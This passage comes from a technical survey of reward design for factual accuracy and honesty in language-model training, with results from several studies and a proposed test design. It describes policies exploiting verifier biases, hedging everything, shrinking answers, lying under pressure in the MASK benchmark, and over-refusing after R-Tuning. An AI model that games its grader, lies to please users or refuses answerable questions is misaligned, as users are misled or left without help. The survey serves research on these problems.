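| Fluent, half the claims false | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Both the average and the product rank the half-false answer above the accurate but thin one, even though people often recommend the product as the stricter rule. The half-false answer has half the precision but two and a half times the quality, so its product is still higher. The product guarantees only that an answer with no true claims gets zero reward.

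The gate rejects the half-false answer, but the policy has no incentive to raise precision from 0.5 to 0.85, since both earn zero. A separate reward for precision, as in the next column, restores that incentive. Without this reward, the policy can also make one false claim in ten with no penalty, because the gate allows errors up to its threshold.

Several recent systems use gates. *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards matching a reference answer only after a judge has found the answer factually grounded. *LazyMem* (2026), which trains a model to select what an AI agent should remember, gives no reward for content that the source does not support, however useful it looks. Partly faithful content passes the gate but earns less than fully faithful content, so the reward doesn't drop straight from full to zero.

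Putting an all-or-nothing factual reward inside a weighted sum creates a different problem. One of the rewards Wang and colleagues tested gave half the weight to whether every factual sentence had support and half to covering a checklist. The first unsupported sentence lowers this reward by 0.5, and further ones don't lower it any more. If every answer in a group contains an unsupported sentence, their rewards differ only in coverage. This could explain why Qwen3-4B lost most of its gain in fully supported answers when the checklist was added. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-based model started with nearly the same share of fully supported answers and kept almost all of its gain.

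Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the two rewards. Models trained this way did poorly on tasks unlike the training questions, as did models trained on support alone. On creative writing, for example, training on support alone cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 20.8 to 10.8 percent. The win rate was 18.0 percent with the weighted sum and 29.2 percent when the sum also included a small relevance term.

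### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects one claim in an answer with ten true claims and a quality score of 0.8. The average of factuality and quality falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and their product falls from 0.80 to 0.72. An all-or-nothing reward falls to zero. The gate at 0.9 still gives the full 0.8, but a second wrong rejection would reduce it to zero.

When a verifier wrongly rejects some true claims, an all-or-nothing rule favours short answers, even if the policy never makes a mistake. If the verifier rejects 5 percent of true claims at random, an answer with five true claims passes 77 percent of the time, one with ten passes 60 percent, and one with 23 passes 31 percent. If the rule required only 90 percent of claims to be verified, the ten-claim answer would pass 91 percent of the time.

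When a verifier misses false claims at random, an all-or-nothing reward limits the harm more than a summed reward does. If the verifier independently approves 20 percent of false claims, it will approve all three in an answer less than 1 percent of the time. Under a summed reward, each false claim it approves adds to the total. But a repeatable trick, such as a phrasing the verifier never flags, gains the policy far more under an all-or-nothing rule, because it secures the entire quality reward.

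Real verifiers seem to reject supported claims more often than they accept unsupported ones. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. A rule that requires support for every claim, like the one in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), would therefore fail many answers that deserve to pass.

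The policy also can't learn from a strict reward until some of its answers pass. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, warns that the training signal vanishes when nearly all answers score zero. With GRPO, one success in a group of eight answers is enough to restore the signal, since that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. But if each answer has a 1 percent chance of passing, only about 8 percent of groups contain a success, compared with 57 percent at a 10 percent chance.

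### The all-or-nothing reward in *Train for Truth*

Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington avoid part of this problem by checking answers only for contradictions with the retrieved web pages. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds none and 0 if it finds any. A claim that the pages do not mention passes, so a correct answer is not marked wrong merely because the retrieved evidence is thin.

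They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on real user requests that call for facts, using eight answers per prompt. One comparison run used the share of supported claims as a continuous reward, and another used a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The long-form column averages the hallucination rate on biographies and on a set of questions about people, places and other entities. The short-form column is the share of wrong answers on two question sets where the model may say "I don't know". The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

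| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form wrong answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating the most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Continuous factual reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

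Training on the quality judge raised long-form hallucination by 3.5 points and barely improved AlpacaEval scores, although short answers improved slightly. In one example Chen and colleagues examined, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on its ten-point scale. These results are further evidence that training on an overall score can reduce accuracy.

On long answers, the all-or-nothing reward reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate by only 3.1 points more than the continuous reward did. The gap was larger for Qwen3-4B, whose rate fell from 66.2 percent to 37.7 percent with the all-or-nothing reward and to 46.9 percent with the continuous one. The two rewards differed more on AlpacaEval, where the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.8 points with the all-or-nothing reward and 12.5 with the continuous one.

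The policy became more accurate mostly by learning to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. Incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the model openly declined to answer 55.2 percent of PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and 27.5 percent of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent on PopQA and from 49.4 to 60.9 percent on GPQA. Correct answers on PopQA fell only slightly, from about 20 to 18 percent of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent. When Chen and colleagues required a guess, accuracy was as high as before training, so training had not erased the model's knowledge.

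### What keeps the answers useful

Chen and colleagues attribute the stable quality to the lack of partial credit, which means the policy gains little from small changes of style. That may explain why the reward is hard to inflate, but not why the answers stay informative. Under the verifier's instructions, omitting information is not an error, so an empty answer or "I don't know" earns 1, the same reward as an accurate, detailed biography.

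The KL penalty supplies that preference. In the exact solution from the first section, training multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor, so the odds between a detailed, error-free answer and an empty one stay the same as in the starting model. Qwen3 rarely returns an empty answer, so the ideal result is Qwen3's own answers with the faulty ones filtered out.

Filtering still favours short answers. Suppose the starting model writes a detailed answer 90 percent of the time and a short one 10 percent of the time. If 10 percent of the detailed answers and 80 percent of the short ones pass the check, 47 percent of the passing answers are short. The penalty prevents training from reducing answers to nothing, but it can't keep them at their original length.

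The choice of β matters more in practice than in this calculation. At 0.001 and 0.003, the exact solution removes almost every failing answer, so the ideal policies are nearly identical. Yet in the ablation, the policy trained at 0.001 wrote very short, uninformative answers and did worse on AlpacaEval, while the one trained at 0.003 did not. The likely reason is that real training never reaches the ideal policy. Short answers pass more often in group after group, so the policy learns to write short answers in general unless a stronger penalty prevents this.

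The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and kept its AlpacaEval score, so the safe value seems to depend on the model. The researchers used 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. They also stopped a run if any general test fell by more than 10 percent, so they used AlpacaEval to help select the model as well as to assess it. Under this rule, the continuous run stopped after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, and still lost 23 percent.

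Results from three other versions of the reward suggest that a pass-or-fail score is not enough by itself. When the continuous reward was converted to a 1 whenever at least half the claims had support, it remained sensitive to style, and answer quality fell. Such a threshold also gives no extra reward for supporting more than half the claims. When the same whole-answer verifier rated answers from 0 to 10, the policy exploited its bias toward certain styles. The successful version combined a check of the whole answer, a strict standard and a KL penalty of the right size.

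### All-or-nothing against a fuller continuous reward

The continuous reward in this comparison had no relevance term, although Chen and colleagues present the reward as the Meta group's approach. In Meta's ablation, adding that term raised the win rate from below 50% to above 50%. Much of the nearly 12-point gap on AlpacaEval could therefore come from the missing term rather than from the difference between continuous and all-or-nothing scoring.

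*Only Say What You Know* compares the two rewards more fairly. It trained five models with each reward and included the detail and relevance terms in the continuous one. The figures are averages over five sets of long-form questions.

| Model | Precision: start | Continuous | All-or-nothing | F1@K: start | Continuous | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
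| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards differ by at most 0.7 points on F1@K, and neither is consistently ahead. Neither raised precision by more than 2.5 points on any model, which is more worrying. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's precision fell from 30.7 to 29.6 percent after training with the all-or-nothing reward. Chen and colleagues had reported a rise from 23.8 to 54.2 percent for the same model on the same kind of task.

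The two studies used different judges and evidence, but those differences seem unlikely to explain why one found a gain of 30 points and the other a small loss. The second group used both rewards as baselines for its own method and may have tuned them less carefully. Because the all-or-nothing reward depends so heavily on the KL weight, an unsuitable value could have removed most of its effect.

For short answers, *FAITH* (2026) found a small advantage for a graded reward that also accounts for the model's uncertainty. On Llama-3-8B, this reward raised precision by 1.52 points over the same model before reinforcement learning, while a reward based only on whether answers were right or wrong raised it by 0.7. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the graded training with a similar set-up, the average gain was 0.33 points, so the 0.8-point difference between the two rewards may not replicate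 either.

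## Rewarding honesty as distinct from accuracy

A factual reward compares what a model writes with evidence, whereas honesty depends on whether the model writes what it believes, with the confidence it has. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition: a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A false belief is an inaccuracy, while a lie is a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to be believed.

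Suppose a user asks which field Lord Rayleigh won his Nobel Prize in (physics), and a verifier gives +1 for a supported claim and −1 for an unsupported one.

| Case | Belief | Statement | Honest? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | None, the answer changes each time | "Physics" | No, it presents a guess as knowledge | +1 |
| Honest mistake | Chemistry | "Chemistry" | Yes | −1 |
| Knowing falsehood that the verifier misses | Physics | "Chemistry", to agree with the user | No | +1 |
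| True claim with unwarranted certainty | Probably physics | "Physics, without any doubt" | Only about the field | +1 |

Only the honest mistake loses reward. Over many answers, the reward tracks honesty better than this, because most guesses are wrong and a decent verifier catches most falsehoods. But it penalizes an honest mistake the same way as a lie that the verifier catches, and the words "without any doubt" have no effect on it.

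In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. If a fourth guess had been right, a factual reward would have reinforced the guess.

### Measuring honesty without measuring knowledge

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a statement that can be true or false, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and to defend an earlier false statement. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the statement neutrally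 three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no statements. A language model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the positions. The pipeline agreed with manual labels on 86.4 percent of 150 examples.

The lie rates of ten leading models of early 2025 ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation may overstate how much honesty declines as compute grows, because a model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and smaller models have consistent beliefs less often.

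Honesty can also change while knowledge stays the same. A short instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 points. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) raised another model's score from 44.8 to 56.8 percent by prompting it to reason about what it knew and whether its instructions conflicted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used the MASK method and found that even models of similar size and accuracy differed in honesty.

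*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares a model with itself more simply, by asking science questions first without context and then with a biography of an expert user who states an answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the study counts that as a lie. But a model may have good reason to defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject. MASK avoids prompts that offer new evidence because they could change the model's belief.

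### The threshold for answering

A reward can discourage guessing by making abstention better than a likely error. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer earn −t/(1 − t), where the developer chooses t between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. One with a 70 percent chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the policy does better to abstain. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

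Training rewards the answers that the verifier approves, which are not always the true ones. If the verifier approves 20 percent of false answers and rejects 10 percent of true ones, an answer with probability p of being true passes with probability 0.2 + 0.7p. With t at 0.75, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p is above about 0.79. With t at 0.9, even an answer that is certain to be true only matches the reward for abstaining, so a severe penalty combined with an ordinary verifier can train a policy to say nothing. A knowing falsehood has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the verifier approves that kind of falsehood more than a fraction t of the time.

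### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which sets t to zero. A guess can never score lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, and so keep selecting models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but graders following its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with a fabricated detail.

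The paper also explains why models have so much to guess about. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, have to be memorized. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, then after pretraining a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

Accuracy can hide how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, as a comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article accompanying the paper, shows. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate, but if each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, it scores −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini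 scores −4.

Others have extended the argument to training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually gives no reward for a response without a matching number, so the model usually gains nothing by declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models learn raters' preference for confident answers.

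The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SimpleQA with four models that were among the strongest in late 2025. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

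| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers ordinary accuracy in every model, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the penalty is applied, the safeguard raises every score. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, since the safeguard also helped when graders applied the same penalty without announcing it. Announcing the penalty also raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the safeguard.

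The same experiment provides a good counterargument. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Even with the right incentive, they overestimated their chances of being correct. Better grading gives developers a reason to fix overconfidence, but it doesn't enable a model to identify which of its answers are wrong.

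Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. They acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". Neither paper trains a model under two grading rules and compares the results.

### TruthRL and its three-valued reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards by training models with GRPO on the question set CRAG. The first gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct was above 50 percent. The second was the same except that abstentions also earned −1.

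The policy doesn't have to report a probability, because one can be estimated from its own samples. Suppose it answers a question eight times, giving two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.51, abstentions 0.30 and wrong answers −0.90. Training makes abstention more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and less likely when the reverse is true. With the two-valued reward, an abstention has the same advantage as a wrong answer.

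The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four question sets. The remaining responses are abstentions.

| Training | Correct, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 58.9 |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for unknown answers | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
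| Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. When answering from memory, the model trained on three values made about a third as many errors, but its share of correct answers was 5.7 points lower. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while the model trained on two values was wrong on nearly all of them. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, however, the three-valued model still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

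Changing the reward for abstention moves the threshold. These results are for CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral setting because it has the best score, measured as correct answers minus wrong ones. That score penalizes errors as much as the neutral reward does. If it deducts 3 points per error instead, the bottom row scores best, with 3.1 against −1.6 for the neutral setting. The right setting therefore depends on how much damage an error does in use. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of control over the trade-off, with the smallest losses in larger models.

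### Deciding claim by claim

A long answer rarely calls for a complete refusal. A model asked for a biography may be sure of the person's profession but unsure of the birth year, and should then state only the profession. The threshold t extends to this case if each true claim earns 1, each false claim earns −t/(1 − t) and each omitted claim earns 0. Suppose t is 0.75 and the model could make five claims, with chances of 95, 90, 80, 60 and 40 percent of being true. The first three would add 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 to the expected reward, while the last two would subtract 0.6 and 1.4, so the best answer contains only the first three.

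*Only Say What You Know* teaches this selection by imitation instead of through a reward. Its method, calibration-aware generation, uses the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers collected reasoning and answers for 5,000 questions from Reddit and used VeriScore to check each reasoning step. They labeled a step "reliable" if its share of supported claims reached a threshold, and labeled other checkable steps "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrote each answer, removing or softening claims that did not come from reliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8 to 79.8 percent.

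The model learned to write the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer in one pass. After training, it produces the labels without a search. A second stage helps smaller models, which are worse at judging reliability. The small model writes its own text and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to those of a larger trained model.

The percentages below are averages over five sets of long-form questions. Recall is the number of supported claims relative to a fixed target.

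| Training | Qwen3-8B, precision | Qwen3-8B, recall | Llama-3.1-8B, precision | Llama-3.1-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Continuous factual reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 |
| The same, with the second stage | 69.7 | 76.8 | | |

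The two factual rewards led Llama to include more in its answers without making its claims more accurate. Calibration-aware generation raised Llama's precision by 7.5 points and its recall by 11.3. For Qwen3-8B, it raised precision by 10.6 points but lowered recall by 6.4, and the second stage recovered more than half of that loss. Part of calibration-aware generation's lead over the two rewards may reflect how well the researchers tuned those rewards.

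The method needs both the labels and the rewritten answers. On biographies, Qwen3-14B's F1@K rose from 43.5 to 54.7 with the full method, but only to 48.1 without the labels and to 46.5 with the labels and the original answers. Randomly changing labels from "unreliable" to "reliable" made answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the model seems to use its labels to decide what to include.

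The best threshold for counting a step as reliable was between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.4, a step can count as reliable even though most of its claims lack support, so the label is only a rough guide to any single claim. VeriScore both supplied the labels and graded the results, which may favour this method. Answers became 56 to 63 percent shorter in the three Qwen models whose length the researchers measured, so readers get fewer doubtful claims but no indication of what the model left out.

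### Refusals, hedges and empty confidence

Training a model to admit ignorance can teach it to refuse questions it could answer. R-Tuning, in the third row of the TruthRL table, teaches a model to write "I don't know" for questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the model then abstained on 91.3 percent of the problems and solved 2.4 percent, down from 83.0 percent before the training. TruthRL solved 84.6 percent and abstained on 2.7 percent. Instructions can have a milder effect of this kind. In a 50-question test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling GPT-4o to abstain without adequate evidence made it decline 10 percent of the answerable questions.

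Refusing to answer at all does even more damage when a question needs a long answer. The abstention method in the previous table cut Qwen3-8B's recall from 79.4 to 32.1 percent. Precision fell too, probably because a refusal contains no supported claims and so scores zero.

Some scoring rules favor blanket hedging, in which a model answers the question but attaches doubt to every claim. MASK treats wording such as "some people say" as taking no position, so a policy trained on its honesty score could get the maximum score without ever taking a position. A claim-checking reward has a similar weakness if its extractor skips hedged sentences. If the extractor instead drops "probably" and checks the rest of the sentence, the hedge doesn't affect the reward.

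To reward confidence words, a developer has to score them. One standard choice is the Brier score, a penalty of (q − 1)² for a true claim and q² for a false one, where q is the stated confidence. If the claim is true with probability p, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. For a claim with a 60 percent chance of being true, stating complete certainty costs 0.40 on average and stating 60 percent costs 0.24. Added to a factual reward, this would penalize the unwarranted certainty in the Rayleigh example.

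A model can be perfectly calibrated and still hedge every claim equally. If 70 percent of its claims are true and it marks each one as "70 percent likely", its confidence matches its accuracy, but the reader can't tell which claims to trust. Its average Brier penalty is 0.21. If it instead correctly gave half its claims 90 percent and the other half 50 percent, the penalty would be 0.17, so the Brier score does reward telling claims apart, though only slightly here.

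Results from existing models give little reason to trust confident wording without such training. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, answers written in an authoritative tone contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones. A model's internal probabilities can be more informative, but training can distort them too. A chart reproduced by Kalai and colleagues shows that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

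### From calibrated accuracy to honesty

TruthRL and calibration-aware generation mostly teach a model calibrated accuracy, which means answering when it is likely to be right. This covers part of honesty because it discourages guesses presented as knowledge. But both methods take their labels from reference answers or search results, and neither measures what the model believes. Their main experiments also don't test whether a model contradicts itself under pressure. A model could learn to abstain on obscure questions and still write a false press statement when a prompt asks for one.

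An alternative is to reward agreement between a model's statements and its neutral answers. If the policy being trained produces both, it can raise its score by giving the same false answer twice. Taking the neutral answers from a frozen copy of the starting model would prevent this, much as some methods build checklists from facts that the starting model already knows. This would still reward repeating the starting model's mistakes, so training would also need a factual reward.

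A simpler approach could borrow a method from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which samples five neutral answers to each question and keeps only questions where the model's consistent answer is also correct. On those questions, a false statement under pressure contradicts both the facts and the model's belief. If developers trained on these questions with pressure added to the prompts, an ordinary factual reward would therefore also penalize lying. This wouldn't cover false beliefs, or a model that knows the answer but says "I don't know". The three-valued reward gives that response 0, the same as a truthful admission of ignorance.

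## Testing whether factual accuracy is protected

When Wu and colleagues rewarded only relevance and completeness, answers became less accurate. They did not reward user approval in that run, although it is the signal most likely to favour a pleasing falsehood. To find out whether a separate factual reward protects accuracy when approval is also rewarded, a developer has to train on both and keep raising the weight on approval.

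### Raising the weight on approval

All runs start from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and use the same prompts, number of steps and KL weight. One run trains on the approval reward alone, one on the factual reward alone and one on both. The approval score should come from people who judged answers without evidence, since raters who see the evidence already reward accuracy. The developer then repeats the approval runs at two and four times the original approval weight, with and without the factual reward.

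The runs without the factual reward are needed at every weight. The table shows factual precision, in percent, for two invented outcomes.

| Weight on approval | No factual reward | With factual reward, outcome A | With factual reward, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| 1 | 57 | 65 | 68 |
| 2 | 53 | 61 | 67 |
| 4 | 47 | 55 | 66 |

In outcome A, raising the approval weight from 0 to 4 lowers precision by 13 points, the same drop as without the factual reward. The factual reward raises precision by 8 points but doesn't slow the decline. In outcome B, the same increase in approval weight lowers precision by only 2 points, as we would expect if the factual reward protected accuracy. Researchers who tested only a weight of 1 would find precision of 65 percent in outcome A or 68 percent in outcome B, compared with 57 percent without the factual reward, and could report either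 as a success.

GRPO complicates the comparison because it divides the total reward by its standard deviation. If the factual and approval rewards are uncorrelated and vary equally, the factual part of the advantage shrinks to 71 percent of its size with the factual reward alone when both have a weight of 1, and to 24 percent when approval has a weight of 4. Precision could fall partly because the factual part has become weaker. Leaving out the division keeps that part constant. The developer should also check that the win rate rises with the approval weight, because otherwise the training has not applied the extra pressure.

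### Prompts that state a false belief

Approval and accuracy rarely conflict on ordinary questions. Someone who asks which gases make up the air is usually happy with the right answer. The conflict is sharper when a user's request assumes something false, as in "I'm preparing a lesson on why carbon dioxide is the third most common gas in the air. Can you help?"

Each test question needs a neutral version, one in which the user states a false belief, and one in which the user states a true belief. The true-belief version shows whether the policy has learned to contradict every user. If the checkpoint answers the neutral version correctly in several attempts, errors on the false-belief version probably come from the user's stated belief rather than a lack of knowledge.

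These prompts also need their own score, the share of answers that accept the false belief. An answer that accepts the error about carbon dioxide and adds 19 true claims still has a factual precision of 95 percent. If the answer relies on the error without restating it, a claim extractor may miss it.

Sets of long-form questions tend to leave such prompts out. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize an older set, LongFact, for asking about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the country existed. Their own set contains only questions that people can answer from public sources. That makes sense for measuring knowledge, but it excludes cases where a model has to correct the user.

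Anthropic tests whether factual accuracy is protected, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card (the developer's report on testing and safety) for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The tests cover false premises and pressure to give in, and the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

### Controls on the measurement

The verifier that supplied the reward should not grade the results, because the policy may have learned to exploit its mistakes. A different judge model with a different source of evidence is better, but its scores can also mislead if its error rate differs between runs. Suppose the judge approves 20 percent of the checkpoint's false claims and rejects 10 percent of the true ones. If true precision is 60 percent, measured precision is 62 percent. If approval training lowers true precision to 55 percent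 but makes false claims more plausible, so that the judge approves 30 percent of them, measured precision rises to 63 percent even though the policy has become less accurate.

People should therefore check a random sample of claims from every run, without knowing which run produced them. Annotators for *FACTORY* needed about 12 minutes per sentence, so checking 100 sentences from each of the eight models in the design above would take about 160 hours.

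The test also needs to control for answer length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench, a medical test graded with checklists. GPT-5.5 has a raw score of 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-6 Astra has 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760 characters. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. This adjustment puts Astra ahead, with 58.3 to GPT-5.5's 56.5.

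The simplest control for factual precision is to compare answers with similar numbers of claims. But approval may cause errors by making answers longer, and matching answers this way would hide that effect. The developer should publish both the matched and unmatched comparisons.

Win rate, precision and the number of supported claims belong in the same table, as in Li and colleagues' LongFact results, because a policy can raise any one of them while lowering the others.

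### How many answers the test needs

Suppose each model answers 200 prompts and the precision of single answers has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the difference between two models is

0.2 × √(2/200) = 0.02.

A two-point gain is therefore only one standard error. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in about a third of comparisons between equally accurate models. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 6. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true two-point difference, the developer would need nearly 1,600 answers per model. Giving both models the same prompts reduces that number, by half if their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

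A small test can miss a real loss of precision. To show that precision has held, the developer should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say 3 points, and require the confidence interval to exclude a loss that large. With 200 separate answers per model, the interval extends 3.9 points in each direction, so the comparison would fail even if both models had the same measured precision. Passing in that case would take about 340 answers per model.

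These figures leave out variation between training runs, which arises because repeating a run with a different random seed gives a somewhat different policy. If precision varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a comparison between two single runs rises from 2 to almost 3 points. Checking more answers doesn't reduce that part of the error, so each setting needs several training runs.

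### FLAME

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the three basic arms of this test with Llama-2 70B. The model had first learned to imitate human answers. It then wrote several answers to each prompt and rated how well they followed the instructions, so the "approval" in this study is a model's judgement. A separate factual reward model split the answers into claims and checked them against retrieved text. The researchers built preference pairs from each score and trained with DPO on the instruction-following pairs, the factuality pairs, or both.

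The first three columns give factual precision in percent on three sets of prompts. The win rate is against the model trained on approval alone.

| Training | Biographies | AlpacaFact | FAVA | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Approval | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
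| Facts | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Both | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |

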